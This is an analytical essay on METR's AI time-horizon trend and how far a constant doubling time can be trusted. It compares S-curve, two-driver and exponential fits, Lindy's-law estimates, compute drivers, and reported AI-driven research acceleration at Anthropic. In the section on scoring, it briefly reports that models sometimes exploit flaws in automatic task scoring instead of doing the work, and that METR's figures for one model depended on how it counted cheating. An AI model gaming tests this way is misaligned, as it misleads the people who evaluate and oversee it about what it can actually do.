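Two steady trends will always look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew fairly steadily, about 1.6-fold a year, and would have tracked the time horizon too. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to separate the effects of time and cumulative production on costs. Only a change in the growth of one input can distinguish between the explanations.

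The shift to RL provides a partial test. Capabilities improved faster after 2024, and METR's data suggest that the doubling time of the time horizon may have shortened from seven months to four. If research compute were the only input driving progress, its growth should have sped up too. Epoch AI's figures show that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. If each dollar bought 49 percent more computing power, research compute grew about 2.7-fold. OpenAI's compute had previously grown almost 3.3-fold a year, the rate that corresponds to a seven-month doubling time, so its growth does not seem to have sped up.

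The assumption that final runs and experiments grow together also looks doubtful. If λ/β is 0.95, the estimate Whitfill and colleagues use elsewhere, then in the model a year without growth in final-run compute should cut time horizon growth by about half. For over two years, leading models used only modestly more training compute than GPT-4, yet progress did not slow.

These facts favor the account in which drivers replace one another, at least over a few years. But RL depended partly on compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and those experiments helped make RL work at scale. Whitfill and colleagues would count RL as part of A, the efficiency of algorithms, which experimental compute produces. In that case, steady growth in compute sets the average pace, and individual techniques speed up or slow progress for a year or two.

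The accounts differ on what happens if growth in research compute slows. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, new techniques should also arrive more slowly or bring smaller gains. If techniques arrive mostly for other reasons, a new one could still keep the trend straight. Sales of AI chips are already growing more slowly than in 2023, but the leading developers have avoided most of the effect by taking a larger share of the chips, so growth in their research compute has not yet slowed for long.

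## AI task horizons and capability indices

Whitfill and colleagues treated METR's seven-month doubling time as the fact to explain. Its reliability depends on how METR converts test results into a length of time and on which years the fit includes.

### From test results to a length of time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and assembled 170 tasks to measure it. Of these, 97 are mostly software tasks that take a person between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 66, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. METR paid skilled people to do most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and used the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task.

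AI models then attempt the same tasks, now six times each, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each model, METR fits this formula to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, now applied to task length instead of calendar time. The fit estimates β, which measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

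For example, on METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80 percent success is usually about a fifth as long as at 50 percent, which implies a β of about 0.86. GPT-5 should then complete about 87 percent of 15-minute tasks and 25 percent of eight-hour ones.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, not how long the AI works, and AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The difficulty is based on how long a person new to the project would take. On some of METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The level of the line is therefore uncertain, but an error that changes all task lengths by the same factor doesn't affect its slope. At a seven-month doubling time, correcting horizons that were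 ten times too long would make every date on the line about two years later.

### How straight the line is

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon h against each model's release date. The original fit had an R² of 0.98. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and the line became slightly less straight. METR (2026) reported that the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days (growth of about 3.6-fold a year), but that it was 131 days for models released since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days for those released since 2024 (about 17-fold).

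If the line were straight, the starting year would make no such difference. The R² of 0.98 is only weak evidence against a bend, because a straight line fitted to seven years of data still has an R² of about 0.97 if the slope more than doubles in the last two years.

The rounded horizons of a few leading models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) show where the pace changed.

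| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Growth was fast up to GPT-4, slowed for almost two years and sped up again with the reasoning models. That looks more like overlapping steps than steady exponential growth, although each row depends on one or two models. In a later fit to METR data up to April 2026, Poleg reports doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The figure since 2023 had hardly changed after several new models came out, which weakens the case for continuing acceleration.

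Growth in Epoch AI's capabilities index sped up at a similar time. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90 percent faster than before. Its later figure is 14 points a year, so growth has been steady since the change.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By this rule, fifteen points a year is a doubling every four months, and the earlier pace of about eight points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months. Both are close to METR's figures, but the agreement is only partly independent because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

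The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears on either chart. Epoch AI found it on three of the several measures it checked, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields good targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared.

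### Acceleration inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported that the line might be bending again at one company. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index of test results showed a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to researchers' use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

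If this is right, AI assistance is a new driver that started to contribute while reinforcement learning was still growing. It is also the feedback loop that Whitfill and colleagues left out of their model. But outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered important. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

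The data can be read in other ways. The blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leaders, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR itself warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

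OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year, rather than twice as fast. A company that starts behind can improve at double speed for a year while the industry's best score stays on its trend line.

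### An S-curve fitted to minutes

Ge and colleagues, whose theorem about multiplied S-curves came up earlier, argued that the line was about to flatten. Their February 2026 paper fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on June 6, 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow.

Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and found a midpoint far in the future. Their result differs from that of Ge and colleagues largely because of the scale on which errors are measured. METR's line minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. On that scale, missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10 percent adds about 190 to the total error, while giving GPT-4 a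 horizon of zero instead of four minutes adds only 16. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models and hardly at all on the first five years of the trend.

METR has replied to such proposals that it has seen no sign of slowing and that early data can't determine an S-curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues made the second point with a simulated epidemic, in which the fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast. In the fit discussed here, the midpoint was five months before the last data point.

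The fitted curve was at half its ceiling in June 2025 and still rising in August, when GPT-5 came out with a time horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. METR published the measurement on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's data ended one month too early to include it.

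Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Part of the gap between that horizon and the paper's ceiling comes from METR's new set of tasks, which also raised GPT-5's horizon to about three hours. Raising the ceiling in proportion would put it at about six hours. In May 2026 METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Both models exceed the adjusted ceiling, so the single S-curve quickly failed.

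### A base model multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues' other proposal, which multiplies a base driver by a reasoning driver, has fared better. The full formula is:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base driver covers pre-training and ordinary post-training, and the reasoning driver is zero for models without reasoning training. Both depend only on the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each matters. Ge and colleagues fitted three shapes for the drivers (S-curves, exponentials and flexible curves called splines) to the models' results on individual tasks. They compared the fits by mean squared error in the horizon. The table gives the square root of that error, in minutes.

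| Fit | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Two S-curves | 14 minutes |
| Two splines | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials | 54 minutes |
| METR's single exponential | 18 minutes |
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in this comparison, but it was the first to fail as a forecast. It was the only one of the five fitted to minimize this error, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they tested every fit on the data used to make it, and that their two-driver versions have more parameters than METR's line.

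In the version with two S-curves, the base driver reaches its midpoint on November 21, 2024, and the reasoning driver on June 6, 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off.

Both were too low. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 5.4 hours for February 2026, which is at the very bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. That does not refute the two-driver model, because a later midpoint or a higher ceiling for reasoning would have fitted the new results. But a two-driver model that can be adjusted this way is little help in predicting when growth will level off. The base driver's early midpoint is also doubtful evidence of saturation, since developers held back the size of their base models after GPT-4 because post-training was cheaper.

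The forecasts diverge in the summer of 2026, but by then METR's tasks could no longer be used to distinguish them, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially, with weaker results on tasks that require judgment.

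That counts against a plateau in mid-2026, though not decisively. After the midpoint, the reasoning driver could still add up to one more doubling, which takes about four months at the recent pace, and the November results came less than six months after the fitted midpoint. Ge and colleagues argued only that a plateau was as plausible as continued growth unless another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrived, and they left others to judge how likely such a breakthrough was.

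### Why a horizon might grow exponentially

METR chose the exponential because it fits, not because a theory predicted it. One possible explanation is that errors compound. According to Ge and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues (2025) study how models carry out long plans that are already laid out, and find that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can still produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes.

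Suppose a task consists of n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability q. It completes the whole task with probability qⁿ, so the 50 percent horizon is the n at which qⁿ equals one half:

n = ln 0.5 / ln q ≈ 0.69 / (1 − q)

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | | 7 |
| 95 percent | 5 points | 14 |
| 97.5 percent | 2.5 points | 27 |
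| 98.75 percent | 1.25 points | 55 |
| 99.375 percent | 0.625 points | 111 |

Each doubling of the horizon takes half as large a gain in accuracy as the one before. If accuracy per step follows a single logistic curve towards 100 percent, the remaining error shrinks by a constant percentage a year once the curve is near the top, so the horizon grows by a constant percentage. A single S-curve can therefore produce a straight line on a log plot without another stacked on it. The line flattens only if the error rate has a floor. If one step in a thousand always fails, the horizon stops growing at about 690 steps.

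Models also correct their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In the formula, catching half of all mistakes has the same effect as making half as many. The two improvements multiply, so one can keep horizons growing when the other slows. If a model caught nearly all of its mistakes, its horizon would grow faster than exponentially.

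The simplest form of this theory does not match METR's results. If errors were independent, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found about a fifth. The pattern of successes fits even less well. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips decided the outcome, six attempts at a task of this length would all succeed or all fail less than a tenth of the time. Tasks of the same length evidently vary widely in difficulty for a model, and much of the growth must therefore come from models learning kinds of tasks they used to fail completely.

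### Few long tasks and uncertain times

Horizons grew so fast that the best models soon reached the longest tasks METR had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at a doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she considered that much too low, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

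Lee quotes a comment in which Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the acceleration of early 2026 may have been a statistical artifact. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

An online post, *How to game the METR plot*, makes a more basic objection. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic relation between success and task length, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the straight line. This is partly right. If the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of length, with ten for every doubling, then solving ten more tasks doubles the horizon. A steady rise in the number of tasks solved therefore produces an exponential rise in the horizon, whatever the tasks are like. But the formula doesn't ensure that the number of tasks solved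 rises steadily, and it rose more slowly between GPT-4 and o1.

By the same arithmetic, the horizon can depend heavily on scoring. If there are only five tasks per doubling among the longest tasks, disallowing five successes there halves the horizon. Models sometimes exploit flaws in a task's automatic scoring instead of doing the work. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the score. METR's June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR did not consider them robust.

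Errors in the human times matter more than they seem to, because they can change the slope of the trend. METR has no times from people who gave up, and 272 of the 558 attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks were unsuccessful. It also relied on guesses more often for long tasks. If the recorded times were right for tasks of a few minutes but four times too long for tasks of a day, the time horizon would have doubled 5.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 instead of 7.5, and the doubling time over that period would have been 6.4 months instead of 4.7.

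In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR took its human completion times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its testers as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from leading universities, which addresses their skill but not the possible bias. Such a bias matters less for the trend in time horizons than for their level, unless these people are unusually fast or slow at long tasks in particular.

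### A neat line and messy work

The METR chart became the best-known picture of AI progress. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes it as an obsession among researchers and investors. Many other measures of AI level off within a year or two as models approach a perfect score. A measure with no upper limit that happened to give a straight line was much more likely to become famous, which is the usual selection effect.

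Several facts limit how much selection can explain here. METR wrote its very short tasks before seeing how models did on them. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on a separate programming test that included estimates of human times, and again found exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time. METR later found similar trends in other fields, though at different levels. The trend also did better after the chart became famous, whereas a trend picked out during a lucky run should do worse. But fame may have contributed to that. According to the Indian Express, AI companies compete over their horizon scores, so the chart may have become a target, as Moore's law did.

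The tasks METR can score automatically are also the ones companies can most easily train on. For the judgment tasks in its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kwa and colleagues had found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones but improved at a similar rate on both.

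AI companies' internal data allow a rough check of METR's trend on real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these four percentages into METR's formula, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, but the October horizon is still far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview.

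At 80 percent success, however, the same calculation gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so the horizon hardly grew. Naam, who adjusts OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets about 16 minutes, and about nine minutes for Google. He argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The 80 percent figures are extrapolations from much longer tasks. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved. If that work was harder, the real improvement was larger.

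METR says the trends at 50 and 80 percent success rates are very similar, so the choice of rate hardly affects the slope. This holds on METR's own tasks but apparently not on OpenAI's. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of these systems. METR replies that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

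*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no chart of AI capability has a proper vertical axis, because no one has a scale whose units always represent the same amount of improvement. On a log plot of horizons, going from one second to two counts as much as going from one day to two. Ge and colleagues gave more weight to doublings at longer horizons and saw a curve that had begun to level off, while METR weighted every doubling equally and saw a line that was still rising. Within weeks, new models had horizons too long to fit the curve on either scale, which settled that dispute but not whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability.

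## How long to trust a constant AI doubling time

Suppose the best AI model can complete 16-hour tasks half the time. If that time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the best model two years later will manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the figure is about 170 hours, or one month. To decide how far to trust the faster pace, forecasters mainly go by the age of the trend, count its drivers, or assume that substitutes will keep turning up.

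### Judging a trend by its age

Scott Alexander defended the first approach in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He begins with three examples of forecasters who announced a bend too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birthrates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Official energy forecasters kept predicting that growth in solar power would flatten, and it didn't. The third example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. Alexander grants that every exponential ends, but argues that the end need not come when someone happens to analyze it.

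He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases don't show how often such forecasts fail. Moore correctly predicted a bend in 1975, while the people who extrapolated airspeed and hard disk density wrongly expected those trends to continue.

Alexander thinks that anyone who understands what drives a trend should use that knowledge. For everyone else he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, so the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A trend that is t years old will end within the next s years only if that share is above t/(t + s). Therefore:

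chance of a change within s years = s / (t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance of a change within two years is then 2/9, or 22 percent, as he says. (He also says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long.)

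The result depends on which change in the trend counts as the last one.

| Last change | Age of the trend | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, start of the scaling era | 7 years in May 2026 | 22 percent |
| April 2024, faster growth in Epoch AI's index | 2.7 years in December 2026 | 43 percent |
| October 2025, faster growth at Anthropic | 1.2 years in December 2026 | 63 percent |

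Someone who only wants to know whether AI will keep improving quickly can reasonably start from 2019, but planning around a four-month doubling time requires starting from 2024, because the earlier pace was slower. The formula's 43 percent chance of a change covers both slowdowns and speed-ups like the one in 2024.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. METR's chart attracted attention because it had already been straight for six years, and people who notice trends only after a long run will tend to see them late in their course. If trends last 20 years on average, like the periods of progress that AI Impacts collected, and end at a constant rate, the chance of an end within two years is lower, at about 10 percent regardless of the trend's age.

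Measurement errors could create an apparent change in the doubling time or hide a real one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) repeats METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons themselves changed more, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

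A constant doubling time may not mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed most of the easy range during the slow period between GPT-4 and o1. If Fithian is right, ability grew even less in that period than the horizon suggests, and the later speed-up was larger than it suggests.

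### Counting the drivers

By 1975, chip complexity had doubled every year for 16 years. Lindy's law would have given an 11 percent chance of the pace changing within two years, but it changed immediately. Moore used his list of drivers to predict the change and roughly what the new pace would be. The table lists drivers for AI in a similar way, with figures mostly from Epoch AI.

| Driver | Recent pace | Known limit | What could follow |
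|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold a year | About 8.6 months, reached around May 2027 | More chips per run, or runs across several data centers |
| Number of chips | Training budgets up 3.5-fold a year | Computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year | A larger share of the chips, for a few years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold a year | At most two more halvings of number formats | Faster memory, better circuit design |
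| Algorithms | About 3-fold a year | None known | AI help with research |
| Reinforcement learning | Compute grew about 10-fold every four months at first | Grows only as fast as total compute once it dominates the budget | Better methods, larger base models |
| AI help with research | May have doubled Anthropic's pace | Compute for experiments, human judgment | Research without human direction |

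None of the known limits would flatten the line on its own. The estimates below assume that the horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rise fivefold and threefold a year. Once training runs stop getting longer, compute would grow more slowly, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 4.6 months. If compute grew only as fast as chip sales, the doubling time would be 5.4 months. If algorithmic progress also slowed in the same proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast of a compute slowdown, it would be seven months. These estimates are rough because leading models have sometimes improved with little extra training compute.

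Forecasters have made such counts before, with mixed results. Epoch AI, for example, expected reinforcement learning to reach the limit of available compute by about mid-2026, but its index had not slowed by September. A count can include only known drivers, so it tends to predict slowdowns too early. Hard disk forecasters made the opposite mistake because they trusted that a known successor would soon be ready.

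The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published the most detailed forecasts of this kind. Its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that tracks effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute a company would need to build an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the company would rather fire its software engineers than give it up.

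The group first used METR's time horizon to set that requirement, but later found serious weaknesses in the method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less effective compute than the one before, which greatly affects the forecast. The group now prefers to measure uplift, or how much faster engineers work with AI. It extrapolates the doubling time of uplift minus one, so going from 1.5 times to twice as fast is one doubling, and going from twice to three times as fast is another.

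The group has erred in both directions. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included a trend line with the horizon growing faster than exponentially. That August, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's horizon at 80 percent success as 25 minutes. Another LessWrong user pointed out that the line required four hours by the end of the year, or more than three doublings in under five months. Scores on a widely used programming benchmark were also lower than forecast, at 75 percent instead of the 85 percent expected by the end of August.

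Progress then outpaced the group's forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

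In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4 percent. Such an unlikely event can happen by chance, but it also suggests that Kokotajlo's range was too narrow. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks that some people are overreacting.

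Outsiders can rarely see the data needed for a good count, but METR's researchers had access to some of it at Anthropic. They looked for limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one within the next 12 months. They were not confident in this conclusion, because their view of the possible limits had changed several times as they received more information. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

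### Expecting another substitute

People who expect the trend to continue often argue that a new driver has always replaced a fading one. Critics object that we can't infer from a series of S-curves how long the flat stretches between them last. AI research had two "winters", from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, when funding and interest collapsed.

The AI winters are hard to find on a chart of chess strength, because programs kept improving as computers got faster. One approach to AI can stall without flattening every measure of AI progress. But a measure that depends on only a few drivers is more likely to flatten when one of them stalls, and how long it stays flat depends on how soon the next driver is ready.

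The usual reply is that large incentives shorten the gaps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in May 2026 that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Higher revenue pays for more chips and experiments, and gives companies a reason to look for the next technique before the current one fails.

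This reply is persuasive for two of the three causes of past stalls. Faster aircraft lacked customers and larger accelerators lacked money, but AI has both. The reply is weaker against the third cause, technical delay, which held back heat-assisted recording and EUV tools even though customers wanted them.

AI techniques probably take less time to develop than new factories or disk heads, because developers can test many of them in software. Even so, by the end of the slow period between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon was about a quarter of what a four-month doubling time would have produced. A similar delay in the late 2020s would matter to anyone with a two-year plan, even if growth then resumed.

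### AI research as a new driver

AI systems could also change the doubling time by improving their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The main evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't account for how long it has lasted.

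If AI has doubled the overall pace, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out the requirement from effective compute, treating better algorithms as "compute multipliers" on training compute. If training compute keeps its old growth rate, the multipliers have to supply all of the extra growth. Cotra estimates that they must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, assuming they used to provide between half and two-thirds of the growth. With Epoch AI's rates, they provided about 40 percent and would have to grow about 3.5 times as fast.

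Finding a multiplier takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so speeding it up by some factor through labor alone requires increasing labor by the square of that factor. Cotra allows for uncertainty in METR's figures by using a speedup of two to three times, which requires researchers to get four to nine times as much done.

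Cotra raises this to about ten because each new multiplier is harder to find than the last. Before AI helped much, companies offset the growing difficulty by steadily hiring more people and buying more compute, much as chip makers did. To hold a faster pace without faster growth in compute, the help from AI has to keep growing. If it rose tenfold once and then stayed there, the trend would eventually return to its old slope at a higher level, as it does after any single S-curve. If more capable models keep giving more help, the line could continue to bend upward. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this would lead to superintelligence within a year.

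According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure is close to Cotra's, but METR considered it very weak evidence because it came from quick, informal polls, and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, and she calls her figure very uncertain.

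Estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put it at 1.5 or more, and a later document for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes unreleased models, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show that the pace increased.

The main evidence against a lasting acceleration is that AI still does some parts of AI development poorly. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35 percent of those that involved launching runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing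 the code that serves models to users. If the harder tasks limit overall progress, speeding up the easier ones adds little. OpenAI's own capability scores and Naam's analysis of its agents' real work also show little acceleration.

The case for acceleration so far rests largely on one company's redacted evidence, but it is strong enough to make an upward bend in the trend about as plausible as a downward one. This is another reason not to assume a constant doubling time for several years ahead.

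### What would raise or lower trust

A four-month doubling time is a reasonable working assumption for the next year. If the current trend is dated from April 2024, Lindy's law gives a 27 percent chance that it will change over the next 12 months, and the known limits would lengthen the doubling time by only weeks. After about two years, the forecast depends on drivers whose limits nobody can estimate well.

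| What to watch | Should raise trust in the current pace | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the largest training runs | It stops growing and the horizon keeps its pace | It stops growing and the doubling time lengthens by much more than a few weeks |
| Developers' research compute | It grows more slowly for a year without affecting the horizon | It slows and the horizon slows with it |
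| The next training technique | Developers adopt it while reinforcement learning still brings gains | Gains shrink while every candidate stays in the laboratory |
| Real research tasks at 80 percent success | Their length grows about as fast as on METR's tasks | Their length stays near 16 minutes |
| Pace at other developers | It stays close to the trend since 2024 | Several of them double their pace, as Anthropic may have done |
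| Revenue | It keeps paying for several times more compute each year | It stalls, or investors stop covering the difference |

If several companies sped up, the line would bend upward, which would lower trust in a constant doubling time just as a slowdown would. A deliberate slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the line could flatten while every driver still had room to grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.
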